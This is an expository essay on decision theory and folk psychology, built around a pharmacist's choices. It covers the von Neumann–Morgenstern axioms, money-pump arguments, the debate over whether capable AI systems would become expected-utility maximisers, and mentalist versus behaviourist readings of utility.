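# Goals or Utility Functions: Two Ways of Describing What an Agent Wants

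## Two descriptions of the same agent

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. A woman goes to the station because she wants to meet her brother and thinks his train arrives at four. Decision theory, the formal study of choice that economists and many philosophers use, assigns a number to each outcome she might bring about. It describes her as taking the option with the highest average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Both descriptions apply to any agent, meaning anything that acts for ends, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a firm or a machine. In easy cases people move between the two without noticing. The cases are harder when people keep to rules, have goals of very different kinds, or wish they wanted something else, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which description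 to rely on there.

### A pharmacist at half past five

Mara is a pharmacist with a small shop. She wants to serve everyone who comes in, and she wants to be home by six. She will not dispense a medicine without a valid prescription, whatever the customer says. She also cares a good deal about the shop's online star ratings and wishes she cared less.

One evening at half past five, a man hands Mara a valid prescription for a cream that she has to mix herself. She will be home by six if the mixing goes well and late if it goes badly. She could make sure she gets home on time by asking him to come back in the morning, but she mixes the cream. Then a woman asks for sleeping tablets and promises to bring the prescription tomorrow. Mara refuses, though she expects a bad rating for it.

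### Beliefs and desires

In the folk vocabulary, Mara wanted to serve the man, believed that mixing the cream would serve him, and so mixed the cream. In general, an agent wants X, believes that doing Y will bring about X, and so does Y. A belief is what the agent takes to be true. A desire is wanting something to be so. A goal is something the agent is trying to bring about, keep, do or avoid, stated in ordinary words. Mara may desire that the rain stop, but she isn't trying to stop it, so stopping the rain is not one of her goals.

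Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes towards something that could be true or false, such as that the man gets his cream. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports that most philosophers accept that such attitudes exist and are central to how people explain, predict and rationalise one another, though some doubt that they exist. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a belief-desire-behaviour triangle, in which a thinking system "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants". An observer who knows two corners can usually say something about the third, for example by predicting what Mara will do from what she wants and believes, or guessing what she wants from what she does and believes.

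We can easily apply this pattern to things that have no wants. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 68 degrees, "thinks" that closing its switch will warm the room, and so closes the switch. Bennett thinks this description is instructive but false. The switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and one physical mechanism explains both. This rule is a policy, meaning that it specifies what the agent does in each situation but not why. Once we know the policy and the mechanism behind it, saying that the thermostat wants something explains nothing more.

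On Bennett's view, Mara differs from the thermostat because no single mechanism explains all the behaviour that her goal explains. To serve customers she deciphers handwriting, telephones surgeries, climbs a ladder and mixes creams. Different sights and sounds trigger these acts, and they use different muscles, but in each case she has evidence that the act will get a customer served. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, an agent has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its behaviour falls under one explanation by a goal and under no one mechanical generalisation. When the condition is met, the goal supports predictions that nothing else would. Bennett's example is an animal of which we can say "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Likewise, if Mara's mixer breaks, we expect her to look for another way to make the cream, even if we have never seen her do it.

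The condition comes in degrees, and some philosophers dislike one of its consequences. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no desire to catch them. Bennett accepts this where one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, and says he would think worse of his theory if it credited such a creature with thoughts. If many different cues led to the same movement, the creature would meet the condition. Daniel Dennett's earlier definition, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), is looser. It counts something as an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A thermostat plausibly counts under Dennett's definition but not under Bennett's. Mara and most of the agents in this debate count under both.

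### Numbers and probabilities

A decision theorist starts from an agent's preferences, which rank one option above another or level with it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defines utility as a measure of an agent's preferences, so the word does not mean pleasure or usefulness here.

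For Mara and the man with the cream, the numbers might be these:

| Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Man served, Mara home by six | 10 |
| Man sent away, Mara home by six | 6 |
| Man served, Mara home late | 4 |

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of finishing in time. Mixing the cream then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Asking the man to come back gives 6 for certain, so she mixes the cream. If she thought the chance was only one in five, mixing would have an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, and she would ask him to come back. If p is the chance of finishing in time, her choice switches at p = 1/3, where 10p + 4(1 − p) = 6.

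From the folk description, anyone would expect Mara to be less willing to start the cream the later it gets, but they couldn't work out the one-third figure. The description also fits either choice, because she wants both to serve him and to get home. To predict which she will choose, an observer has to add how strong each want is and how likely she thinks she is to be late, which is most of the information in the table.

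Doubling all the numbers in the table, or adding a hundred to each, would change none of Mara's choices, because only the relative spacing of the numbers matters. That spacing usually comes from a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a utility function. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* explains how the two best-known versions differ. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's derives both probabilities and utilities from her preferences.

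The rest of Mara's description is harder to fit into the table. For example, she has a rule against handing over a medicine without a valid prescription. A decision theorist could put −1,000 on every history in which she breaks it. A history is a whole course of events, including the agent's own acts, not just the state of the world at one moment. The number has to go on histories because by tomorrow evening the same tablets may be in the same bathroom cabinet whether or not Mara broke her rule to get them there. Whether a very low number captures what "will not" means is disputed.

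The folk vocabulary can say in one short sentence that Mara wishes she cared less about the ratings. The wish is harder to express in the table. Suppose each extra star is worth half a point to her. She wishes that value were smaller, but the table has no number for this wish. The decision theorist can either expand the outcomes to include what Mara will want next year or leave the wish out.

### One theory or two

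One view is that the two descriptions don't compete, because decision theory is folk psychology written out with care. David Lewis (1974) held something close to this in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. Part of his answer is a principle of rationalisation. Given a list of things Karl might do at a given moment, exactly one of which he will do, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him should give the one he does an expected utility at least as high as any other on the list.

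Lewis denied that this brings a specialist's theory into common sense. He wrote that decision theory without its frills is "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". It works out the consequences of well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. On this view, a friend of Mara's already half knew everything about her in the table above.

But much of the folk account lies outside this core. Rationalisation is only one of the six principles on Lewis's list, and it concerns only how wants and beliefs lead to action. Another, the principle of charity, concerns what people want and believe. We should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have reached from his evidence and roughly the basic values we have, with some allowance for his training, which may have taught him to like raw eel. Expected utility by itself includes no such principle. If Mara cared only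 that her prescriptions were in blue ink, she could still maximise expected utility as faithfully as the real Mara does. Her friends would find her baffling, because the folk theory includes many expectations about what a pharmacist, or any person, is likely to want. So even if Lewis is right that the two accounts share a core, someone who replaces the folk account with a bare utility function loses those expectations.

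### The dispute between Ngo and Demski

The comparison came up more sharply in 2021, when Eli Tyre wrote on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, that he doubted utility functions are a good abstraction for agents in general, including very capable ones. He had long taken a utility function to be the natural way to express what an agent wants, but now suspected that it was one possible abstraction among several, and one that emphasises the wrong features. He offered this as a half-baked intuition, without proof. His doubt bore on AI risk because many of the classic arguments assume that capable agents tend to become maximisers. Tyre was no longer sure that those arguments held up if real agents are not much like utility maximisers.

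Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Abram Demski, were among those who replied. Ngo asked what utility theory adds to the folk theory of agency, which he thought does better in two respects. Many people have goals of following a rule, and these look very complicated as utility functions. People also have meta-goals, or goals about their own goals, while utility theory assigns value to a single type of thing. Demski answered that utility theory adds formality. Nobody had produced a formal theory of naive goals to compete with it, and he thought that anyone who tried to formalise goals would end up with essentially utility theory. Ngo was not satisfied, because he doubted that formalising an idea is enough to make it a better guide.

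Each of them conceded more than this outline suggests. Ngo agreed that the folk theory misses things that utility theory brings out, mostly about probability, such as the one-third in Mara's case. Demski said that simple policies often describe realistic agents better than simple goals do, and he thought utility functions in the strict sense are too restrictive. Ngo was mainly concerned with the content of goals, namely whether an advanced AI system would want something like obeying people or something bizarre, and he was unsure how much utility theory helps with that. Demski was thinking more about what one can work with formally.

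### Four jobs for an account of an agent

Some of this disagreement is about what the account is for. Demski himself noted that people use utility theory both to predict what agents will do and to represent their own preferences. It could fail at the first and still be worth having for the second. Explaining an agent and designing one are two further uses, and there is no reason to expect the same account to be best for all four.

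Suppose Mara's assistant only wants to predict accurately whether she will take another customer at ten to six. A policy may predict this better than either of the richer accounts. After three years at the counter, the assistant knows that late in the day Mara fills repeat prescriptions and puts off anything that needs mixing, even if he doesn't know why. But he can't use this rule to predict what she will do on an evening when the power fails. Demski expected simple goals and beliefs to predict behavior better than simple policies in new situations where people have time to think.

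Explaining an agent's behavior is harder than predicting it. The assistant's rule may predict every refusal without explaining to a customer why the assistant refused. Bennett concedes that each of an animal's movements has a chemical explanation more basic than any desire. The desire is still useful because it groups movements that chemistry would leave unconnected. A utility function also has to add something to the explanation, and it can't if it is inferred only from the choice in question. For example, if the only evidence that "home late" is worth 4 to Mara is that she mixed the cream, the 4 cannot also explain why she mixed it.

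An engineer who wants a machine to do Mara's work would find "Serve everyone who comes in" too loose to build from. It's unclear whether the goal covers a caller who only wants to chat, or what it requires when two people arrive together and there is time for one. Giving each option a number would settle such cases, but numbers that are good for ranking options may be useless for building the thing that does the ranking. Ngo has compared utilities to health points in a video game, which a character loses with each injury and dies without. A doctor might use such a score to decide whom to treat first, but couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, because the score isn't defined for cells and tissues. Ngo thinks people make a similar mistake when they reason about the design of AI systems in terms of utilities.

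Finally, Mara may want to state her own values, for instance in a letter to the pharmacist who will cover for her in August. Her past behaviour is weaker evidence here than for the other jobs. She has often stayed late to please a customer who looked likely to leave a bad review, so any account that fits her behaviour closely will give ratings a good deal of weight. Mara would not include ratings in the letter as one of her values.

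## How a utility function is built from preferences

Mara couldn't have found the 10, 6 and 4 in her table by introspection. She knows she would rather get home by six than be late, but she would struggle to put a number on how strongly she prefers it. In the survey *Decision Theory*, Buchak doubts that people in general can find their precise utilities this way.

Early writers on gambling avoided the problem because they counted money. Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout. Under that rule, a person should accept any price to play a game that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on, because each possible prize adds 50 cents to the average, making it infinite. Few people would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's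 wealth. But he used the same curve for everyone, and a curve for money doesn't measure how much Mara minds turning a customer away.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced a way to derive an agent's utilities from her preferences. She only has to say which of two options she prefers, but some of the options are lotteries, which yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. Her answers determine her utilities if they obey four axioms.

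### The axioms and the theorem

Write X ≻ Y if the agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y if she is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y if one or the other holds. Write pX + (1 − p)Y for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the axioms in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both). Mara can rank any two options or call them level. She never finds them too different to compare, though some philosophers think that a sensible person might.
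- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If she likes mixing creams at least as much as phoning surgeries, and phoning surgeries at least as much as stocktaking, she likes mixing creams at least as much as stocktaking.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. However bad Z is, she would give up Y and risk Z for a good enough chance of X. However good X is, a large enough risk of Z would make her settle for Y.
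- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and soup to a coin toss between coffee and soup. She will get only one of the two drinks or the soup, so the soup gives her no reason to change her mind about the drinks.

The theorem concludes that, for an agent who obeys all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

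X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. In words, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that the proof also needs some ordinary algebra for combining lotteries. For example, a half chance of a half chance of a prize has to count as a quarter chance of it.

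### Finding a number for Mara

The man who wanted the cream could come back in the morning. On other evenings the last customer can't wait, and then Mara would rather be late than leave anyone without their medicine. Call the possible results of such an evening A, B and C:

| Outcome | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| A | Everyone served, Mara home on time |
| B | Everyone served, Mara home late |
| C | Mara home on time, someone unserved |

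Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes A ≻ B ≻ C. Then u(B) lies between u(A) and u(C), but the ranking doesn't determine where. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To place u(B), we need to know the largest risk of C the agent would accept for a chance at A, rather than take B for certain.

Suppose a colleague across town might come over and fill the last prescription. If Mara leaves it to him, the result is A if he arrives and C if he doesn't. If she stays and fills it herself, the result is B. She would leave it to him if he were 90% likely to come, and she would stay if he were only 50% likely. At some probability in between, she is indifferent between leaving and staying. If that probability is 70%, then B ~ 0.7A + 0.3C, so u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

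That answer commits her to others. If the colleague is 80% likely to come, leaving it to him has an expected utility of 0.8, so she must leave it to him. We can show why by building the 80/20 lottery out of the 70/30 one. Mara rolls a die. On a five or a six she gets A outright, and on anything else she gets the 70/30 lottery. Her chance of A is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8. She prefers A outright to the 70/30 lottery, so by independence she must prefer this arrangement to getting the 70/30 lottery whatever she rolls. She ranks the 70/30 lottery level with B, so she must prefer the arrangement to B too. If she insisted on staying, no assignment of numbers to A, B and C would describe her as maximising expected utility.

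We can also use the 0.7 to rank lotteries that Mara has never thought about. For example, since she is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, an even chance of B or C is as good to her as a 35% chance of A with C otherwise. She should therefore give it up for a 40% chance of A with C otherwise. The proof of the theorem generalises this method by replacing every outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst, then comparing lotteries by their overall chance of the best. On this scale, Mara's utility for an outcome is the lowest chance of A, with C otherwise, that she would accept in exchange for it.

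### Why the scale and the zero are arbitrary

As with the 10, 6 and 4, we can rescale these numbers without changing any of Mara's choices. If we had set u(A) = 30 and u(C) = 20, u(B) would have been 27. In general, if u describes her preferences, so does v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so its expected value under v is a times its expected value under u, plus b.

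B has 70% of the utility of A on the first scale and 90% on the second, so neither percentage is a fact about Mara. Buchak likewise does not count the zero point as a "real" fact about an agent's utilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a different survey with the same title, points out that the ratios between differences in utility stay the same. The step from B up to A is 30% of the step from C up to A on both scales, and would be on any other scale that fits Mara's preferences. Economists often use such ratios to measure someone's risk aversion.

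Squaring the first set of numbers would keep A, B and C in the same order but change the gaps between them. B would drop to 0.49, implying that Mara would leave the prescription to a colleague who was only 60% likely to come. She wouldn't, so the squared numbers misrepresent her preferences.

### A short way to write preferences down

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks of the theorem as a result about compression. Suppose there are N ways an evening could go. To write down Mara's choice for every pair, we would need N(N − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for 100 outcomes. If her choices are transitive, we can list the 100 outcomes from best to worst and read her choice for any pair from the list.

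The saving is much larger once we include lotteries. There are infinitely many even for three outcomes, because the probabilities can vary continuously, so nobody could write down a choice for each pair. An order of merit doesn't cover them either. We saw this with Mara, whose ranking of A, B and C left open what she would do about her colleague. But if she obeys the axioms, 100 numbers are enough to settle her choice between any two lotteries over the 100 outcomes. (Writing down a real number exactly may take infinitely many digits, a technicality that Shah sets aside.)

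On this reading, the theorem allows any number for any outcome, so it gives no guidance about what to want. Shah also considers an agent that can predict everything with certainty. It would never face a lottery, so the theorem would imply little more than that its preferences are transitive. He thinks arguments about the danger of AI depend on how an AI system would rank particular outcomes, and that the axioms have almost no bearing on that ranking.

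But we can compress Mara's preferences in this way only if they obey the axioms. If they don't, the theorem gives us no reason to expect a utility function or to think she should change her preferences.

### The professor and the dean

One argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks one will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. In the AI version, highly capable agents won't let this happen to them, so they will obey the axioms and, by the theorem, act as if they were maximising expected utility. Bales traces this version to the researchers Steve Omohundro, who hinted at it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it.

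Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Gustafsson opens with an example that goes back to a 1955 paper, in which someone can choose among three university jobs: full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers associate to assistant and full to associate, because each time he gains prestige for slightly less money. But the difference in pay between full and assistant is large enough that he prefers assistant to full, which makes his preferences circular.

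He starts with the contract for the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant professorship for $20, and he pays. He then pays another $20 to move up to associate and another $20 to move up to full. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A candidate who knows which trades he will be offered can avoid this. He can see that if he moves from assistant to associate professor, he will then pay to move to full professor. The second trade would therefore amount to paying to exchange the assistant professorship for the full one, which he doesn't want. So he stops after the first trade, with a job he prefers to the one he started with.

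*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this with a pump that works on people who look ahead. In terms of the dean, the candidate again holds the full professorship, and the dean tells him in advance that he will make up to three offers:

1. Pay $20, keep the full professorship, and the meeting is over.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange the full professorship for the associate one, and the meeting is over.
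3. If he refuses that too, he can exchange the full professorship for the assistant one.

The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, he would take the assistant professorship. Refusing the second would therefore leave him as an assistant professor, so he would accept it and become an associate professor. Refusing the first would then leave him as an associate professor, so he pays $20 to be a full professor instead, as long as the $20 doesn't outweigh the prestige. Yet he could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

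Given the candidate's preferences, paying at the first offer seems the reasonable choice. Gustafsson agrees, and blames the preferences, because they are why the candidate can't rely on himself to refuse the other two offers.

### Two tickets in a prize draw

A money pump that exploits violations of independence needs an element of chance. Suppose Mara's wholesaler runs a prize draw in which one ticket in four wins. A winning blue ticket gives her a week's holiday. A winning red ticket gives her one spin of a wheel, with an 80% chance of a two-week holiday and a 20% chance of nothing. Before the draw, a blue ticket gives her a 25% chance of one week and a red ticket a 20% chance of two weeks. Mara thinks the chances are about the same and prefers red. But if she had to choose between a guaranteed week and a spin of the wheel, she would take the week.

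Many people have preferences of this kind, and they break the independence axiom. If X is the week, Y the spin and Z no prize at all, she prefers X to Y but prefers ¼Y + ¾Z to ¼X + ¾Z. A sales rep who knows this can take her money as follows:

1. Mara has a blue ticket. The rep offers her a red one in exchange for it and £5, and she accepts.
2. The draw takes place. Three times out of four she wins nothing. The blue ticket would have won nothing as well, and she is £5 poorer.
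3. If her ticket wins, the rep offers to replace the spin with a certain week's holiday for another £5. She accepts. She has exactly what the blue ticket would have given her, and she is £10 poorer.

Mara loses however the draw turns out. If she looks ahead, she will refuse the red ticket because she would only trade the spin away. But the rep can adjust the scheme. He gives her a red ticket at the start and says that, if it wins, she may swap the spin for the certain week for free. Mara knows that she would swap, which makes her red ticket no better than a blue one. She prefers a red ticket without the swap, so she pays the rep £5 to withdraw the offer, even though she could have got the same result for free by declining to swap.

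Mara could avoid the pump by deciding before the draw to spin the wheel, and then doing so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects it because he holds that what is rational at any point depends only on the outcomes still available to the agent. On his view, once the ticket has won, the three-in-four chance of getting nothing has passed and shouldn't affect whether Mara takes the certain week. The pump depends heavily on this assumption. Someone who thinks it can be rational to carry out a plan because they made it can have both of Mara's preferences without losing the £5.

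### The diner who pays to be hungry

Eli Tyre wasn't convinced that paying to go around in a circle is bad. He imagined someone who is hungry, eats a very good meal, feels full, and then happily pays to be hungry again right away so that she can enjoy another. Technically she is a money pump, because she pays to leave a state and then pays to return to it. But she would do it again and would probably recommend the service to her friends.

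The natural reply is that she values going from hungry to full, or the pleasure she gets on the way, rather than either state itself. If we describe the outcomes as histories, the second meal is a further pleasure and she never returns to where she started. Thoma shows how this works for any cycle. If someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, we can label a as a₁ where it comes first and a₂ where it comes last. Then she prefers b to a₁, c to b, and a₂ to c, and her preferences no longer form a cycle.

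If theorists could always count outcomes as different in this way, they could make the professor's preferences consistent too, and any behaviour would fit some utility function. Philosophers have therefore proposed limits. Thoma reports a rule from Philip Pettit under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a quality the agent cares about. The diner passes this test because she cares about eating the meal. The professor fails it, unless he enjoys negotiating with deans, because he has the same contract he had at the start of the meeting.

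Tyre expected this reply and thought the same problem would arise again, because an agent might like to rotate among changes just as the diner rotates among states. He agreed that one can always construct a utility function to represent such behaviour. But if money pumps no longer worry us, he couldn't see why we should construct one, or why it would be a natural way to express what the agent wants.

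Tyre's example shows that paying to return to an earlier state is a mistake only if the agent got nothing she wanted along the way. We can usually find out whether she did by offering a cheaper route. The diner would be glad to pay less, but she would still want the same meals. The professor would be glad to have his contract back without the trades, because they gave him nothing he wanted.

### Thinking time as the money

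Buchak reports that philosophers generally take a money pump as a sign of an internal defect, not as a practical danger. The agent likes each trade separately but dislikes the same trades as a package, so she values one thing differently under two descriptions. Defenders of the axioms therefore don't have to suppose that people often exploit such agents.

Abram Demski also wanted an argument that didn't need a swindler. He complained that the usual stories require a magical genie who can exchange any situation for any other for a fee. He instead reads "X ≻ Y" as a fact about how someone deliberates. Suppose Mara is deciding what to have for dinner. She has settled on pizza, but then she thinks of curry, prefers it, and makes it her new default. Next she thinks of noodles and prefers those to curry, but then notices that she prefers pizza to noodles. If nothing else intervenes, she keeps cycling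 through the three options and never gets dinner. On Demski's view, the cycle wastes her thinking time, and she would do better to treat the three as equally good and look for something better than all of them.

On this reading, Demski's objection does not apply to the cycle that Tyre's diner goes through. She wants to eat the first meal before she is hungry again, and imagining the sequence would be no use to her, so she isn't stuck in thought.

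Treating preference as something an agent does in thought also helps with preferences over things that nobody can trade. Someone might hope that an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. To test this hope by her behaviour, we would have to give her something like a button that makes the conjecture true, and she might press it only because she likes its colour. On this view, she only has to compare the two possibilities in thought. Demski admits that this assumes agents can make such comparisons between abstract statements, and real minds might not work that way.

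Demski's argument supports only some of the axioms. Mara's preferences about the prize draw break independence, but they needn't contain a cycle. She can rank the blue ticket, the red ticket, the certain week and the spin in one consistent order and stop thinking. Even if her preferences about food form a cycle, she could stop deliberating by setting a time limit and eating whatever she had in mind when it ran out. Demski also allows that animals may have evolved inconsistent preferences because these were the best available way of steering them towards what helped them survive and reproduce.

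### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales thinks the money-pump argument fails as a prediction about AI systems at least roughly as capable as people.

Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Gustafsson has pumps he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Consider an AI system that would rather settle for B than take any risk of C, however small, to get A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. The payments aren't a guaranteed loss, even if they look foolish, because each one reduces the risk of C. Bales suggests that a system might behave like this if it were designed to promote wellbeing and treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A theorist can respond by using a formal model that does without continuity,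 or by keeping the axiom as a convenient simplification.

Bales also doubts that capable systems would bother to make themselves immune to the money pumps that do work. The argument that they would is that developers work hard to make AI systems competent and discard the ones that do badly, and an agent that throws away resources is to that extent incompetent. But Bales points out that companies are also under pressure to decide well, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's preferences can be transitive, yet the board's preferences form a cycle. Companies still vote, presumably because pumps are rare in practice or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. Bales calls this argument handwavy, and a board of three people with different aims is not a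 close model of a single trained system.

More concretely, he argues that immunity to a money pump is worth nothing if nobody operates the pump. To exploit a cycle in an AI system's preferences about some rare mineral, a person would have to know about the cycle, want to take advantage of it, and have the mineral. Someone who met all three conditions could probably find an easier way to exploit the system. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or superior knowledge, which work just as well on an agent with flawless preferences.

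A money pump doesn't need an operator, since events can lead an agent round a cycle by accident. A training process that scores an AI system on its results would penalise that waste. Bales accepts that events can act as a pump, but thinks this is a reason to expect immunity only to the cycles a system is likely to run into. He suggests that a system might come closest to maximising expected utility in situations like those it met in training.

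Full immunity would also take a lot of effort. Some of the effort spent on making a system's preferences consistent could instead be spent on teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the system distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world, so it would have to approximate. A system with cyclic preferences also might not want to remove the cycle. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, even though its maker prefers C.

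Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still thinks the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, particularly in situations they often meet or where people could actually take advantage of them. This is a claim about behaviour, and it leaves open whether such a system would contain anything resembling a utility function.

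## Whether utilities are states of mind or summaries of choice

We gave "everyone served, Mara home late" a utility of 0.7 because of what Mara would do about her colleague across town. The number might measure how much she wants that outcome compared with the other two, in which case it describes something in her mind that leads her to stay or go. Or it might be shorthand for her choices, so that 0.7 means only that she would stay if the chance of her colleague coming were below 70% and leave if it were above. Most philosophers who write on decision theory hold the first view, called mentalism, while the second, behaviourism, is still common among economists.

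*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives the example of Franz, who buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist would describe his desire for coffee with a utility function and his belief that Starbucks had some with probabilities. A mentalist thinks those utilities and probabilities stand for states of mind as real as electrons, while a behaviourist thinks they redescribe a pattern in what Franz buys.

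If the mentalists are right, decision theory is a numerical version of folk psychology. Mara's friend and the decision theorist are describing the same wants and beliefs, and the better account is the one that is more accurate or more usefully detailed. But the decision theorist could then predict every choice Mara makes and still be wrong about her. For example, she may never weigh serving the man against getting home, if she simply doesn't start a cream after a quarter to six.

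If the behaviourists are right, the table only has to fit Mara's choices. It doesn't compete with her friend's explanation because it makes no claim about why she chooses as she does. This is partly why Richard Ngo compares utility theory with behaviourist psychology. A behaviourist can still say that the table explains her choice in a weaker sense. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) cites Little, an early defender of the behaviourist reading, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain of England even though mapmakers work only from the terrain. Similarly, the table shows how tonight's choice fits with her other choices.

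### Pots, pans and electrons

In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They held that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. Suppose one economist says Mara mixes the cream out of kindness, and another says she does it because she fears complaints. If both explanations imply the same choices in every situation, Gul and Pesendorfer would treat them as equivalent.

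Dietrich and List reject both claims. They see no reason for economists to rule out evidence from what people say or from measurements of their bodies, since scientists in other fields keep finding ways to observe things that earlier generations could only speculate about. They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how the owners lived. Few people doubt that electrons exist, though all anyone sees of one is the vapour trail it leaves in a cloud chamber. Psychologists and linguists largely gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, partly because it is hard to explain how children learn to speak if they do nothing but respond to stimuli.

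Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decision theory to brain physiology. Dietrich and List want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, which they consider real but not a topic for neuroscience alone.

These arguments allow economists to treat desires as real and look for evidence of them, but they don't show that the numbers in any particular model measure those desires. The vapour trail is good evidence for electrons because physicists can't explain it as well without them. Mara's choices would be similarly good evidence for a utility function in her head if nothing else explained them equally well, but her quarter-to-six rule might.

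### Explaining people and advising them

Samir Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right reading depends on the purpose. He thinks the mentalist reading is better for describing how people behave, but that we need the behaviourist one to say how people should choose.

Mentalism suits description because a number that only records Mara's choice can't also explain it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez likewise holds, according to Buchak's (2009) review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, that a utility function that only measures choices is useless for explaining them and has limited value for predicting them.

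The normative half of Okasha's view is more surprising, because good advice would seem to depend on what people really want. But suppose that 10, 6 and 4 do measure the strength of Mara's desires. She could still ask why she should go by their average rather than, for instance, giving extra weight to the worst result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't give her a reason, because its numbers needn't match the strength of her desires. A behaviourist doesn't face this question, because he chose the numbers so that ranking options by their average would match her preferences, and he advises Mara only to obey the axioms.

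Bermúdez thinks this advice is too weak. Mara can follow it by making her preferences consistent, but it gives her little help in a situation unlike any she has faced. If a customer collapses in the shop, whatever she does will help determine her utility function, so the function can't show that she chose badly.

One remedy is to count something as a preference only when a person's choices and words agree. Mara often stays late to please a likely reviewer but says she would rather go home. Under this proposal, she has no settled preference until she decides whether to endorse what she does or what she says. Bermúdez objects that this is a new decision, which she can't make without already having a settled preference about it.

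He concludes that no single interpretation of decision theory can guide, assess and explain people's choices. None can do even one of these jobs, he argues, because the jobs depend on each other. For example, he holds that a theory can't be a standard for judging Mara's decisions unless she can use it to make them. Buchak finds his case against a single all-purpose interpretation mostly convincing but doubts the stronger conclusion, because we can criticise someone for overlooking an option even though, by his own account, that person couldn't have deliberated about it. If Buchak is right, we can use one interpretation to explain Mara's choices and another to advise her.

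### Thoma's coffee and tea

Thoma argues that anyone who wants to explain people by their beliefs and desires should accept the behaviourist reading, even though it looks like a poor choice for that purpose.

Thoma's argument develops a point that she credits to Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*. He held that people's attitudes to a whole outcome come entirely from their attitudes to its properties, and called this a "platitude of desiderative structure". Mara likes the evening because the man gets his cream and she is home by six. A utility function gives the whole evening a 10 without showing which properties earned it, so if Pettit is right, it leaves out the desires that explain the 10. Thoma makes the weaker claim that attitudes to the properties explain at least part of any attitude to the whole.

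One morning Thoma drinks coffee, and the next morning she drinks tea, though both drinks were available each day. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would leave her less nervous.

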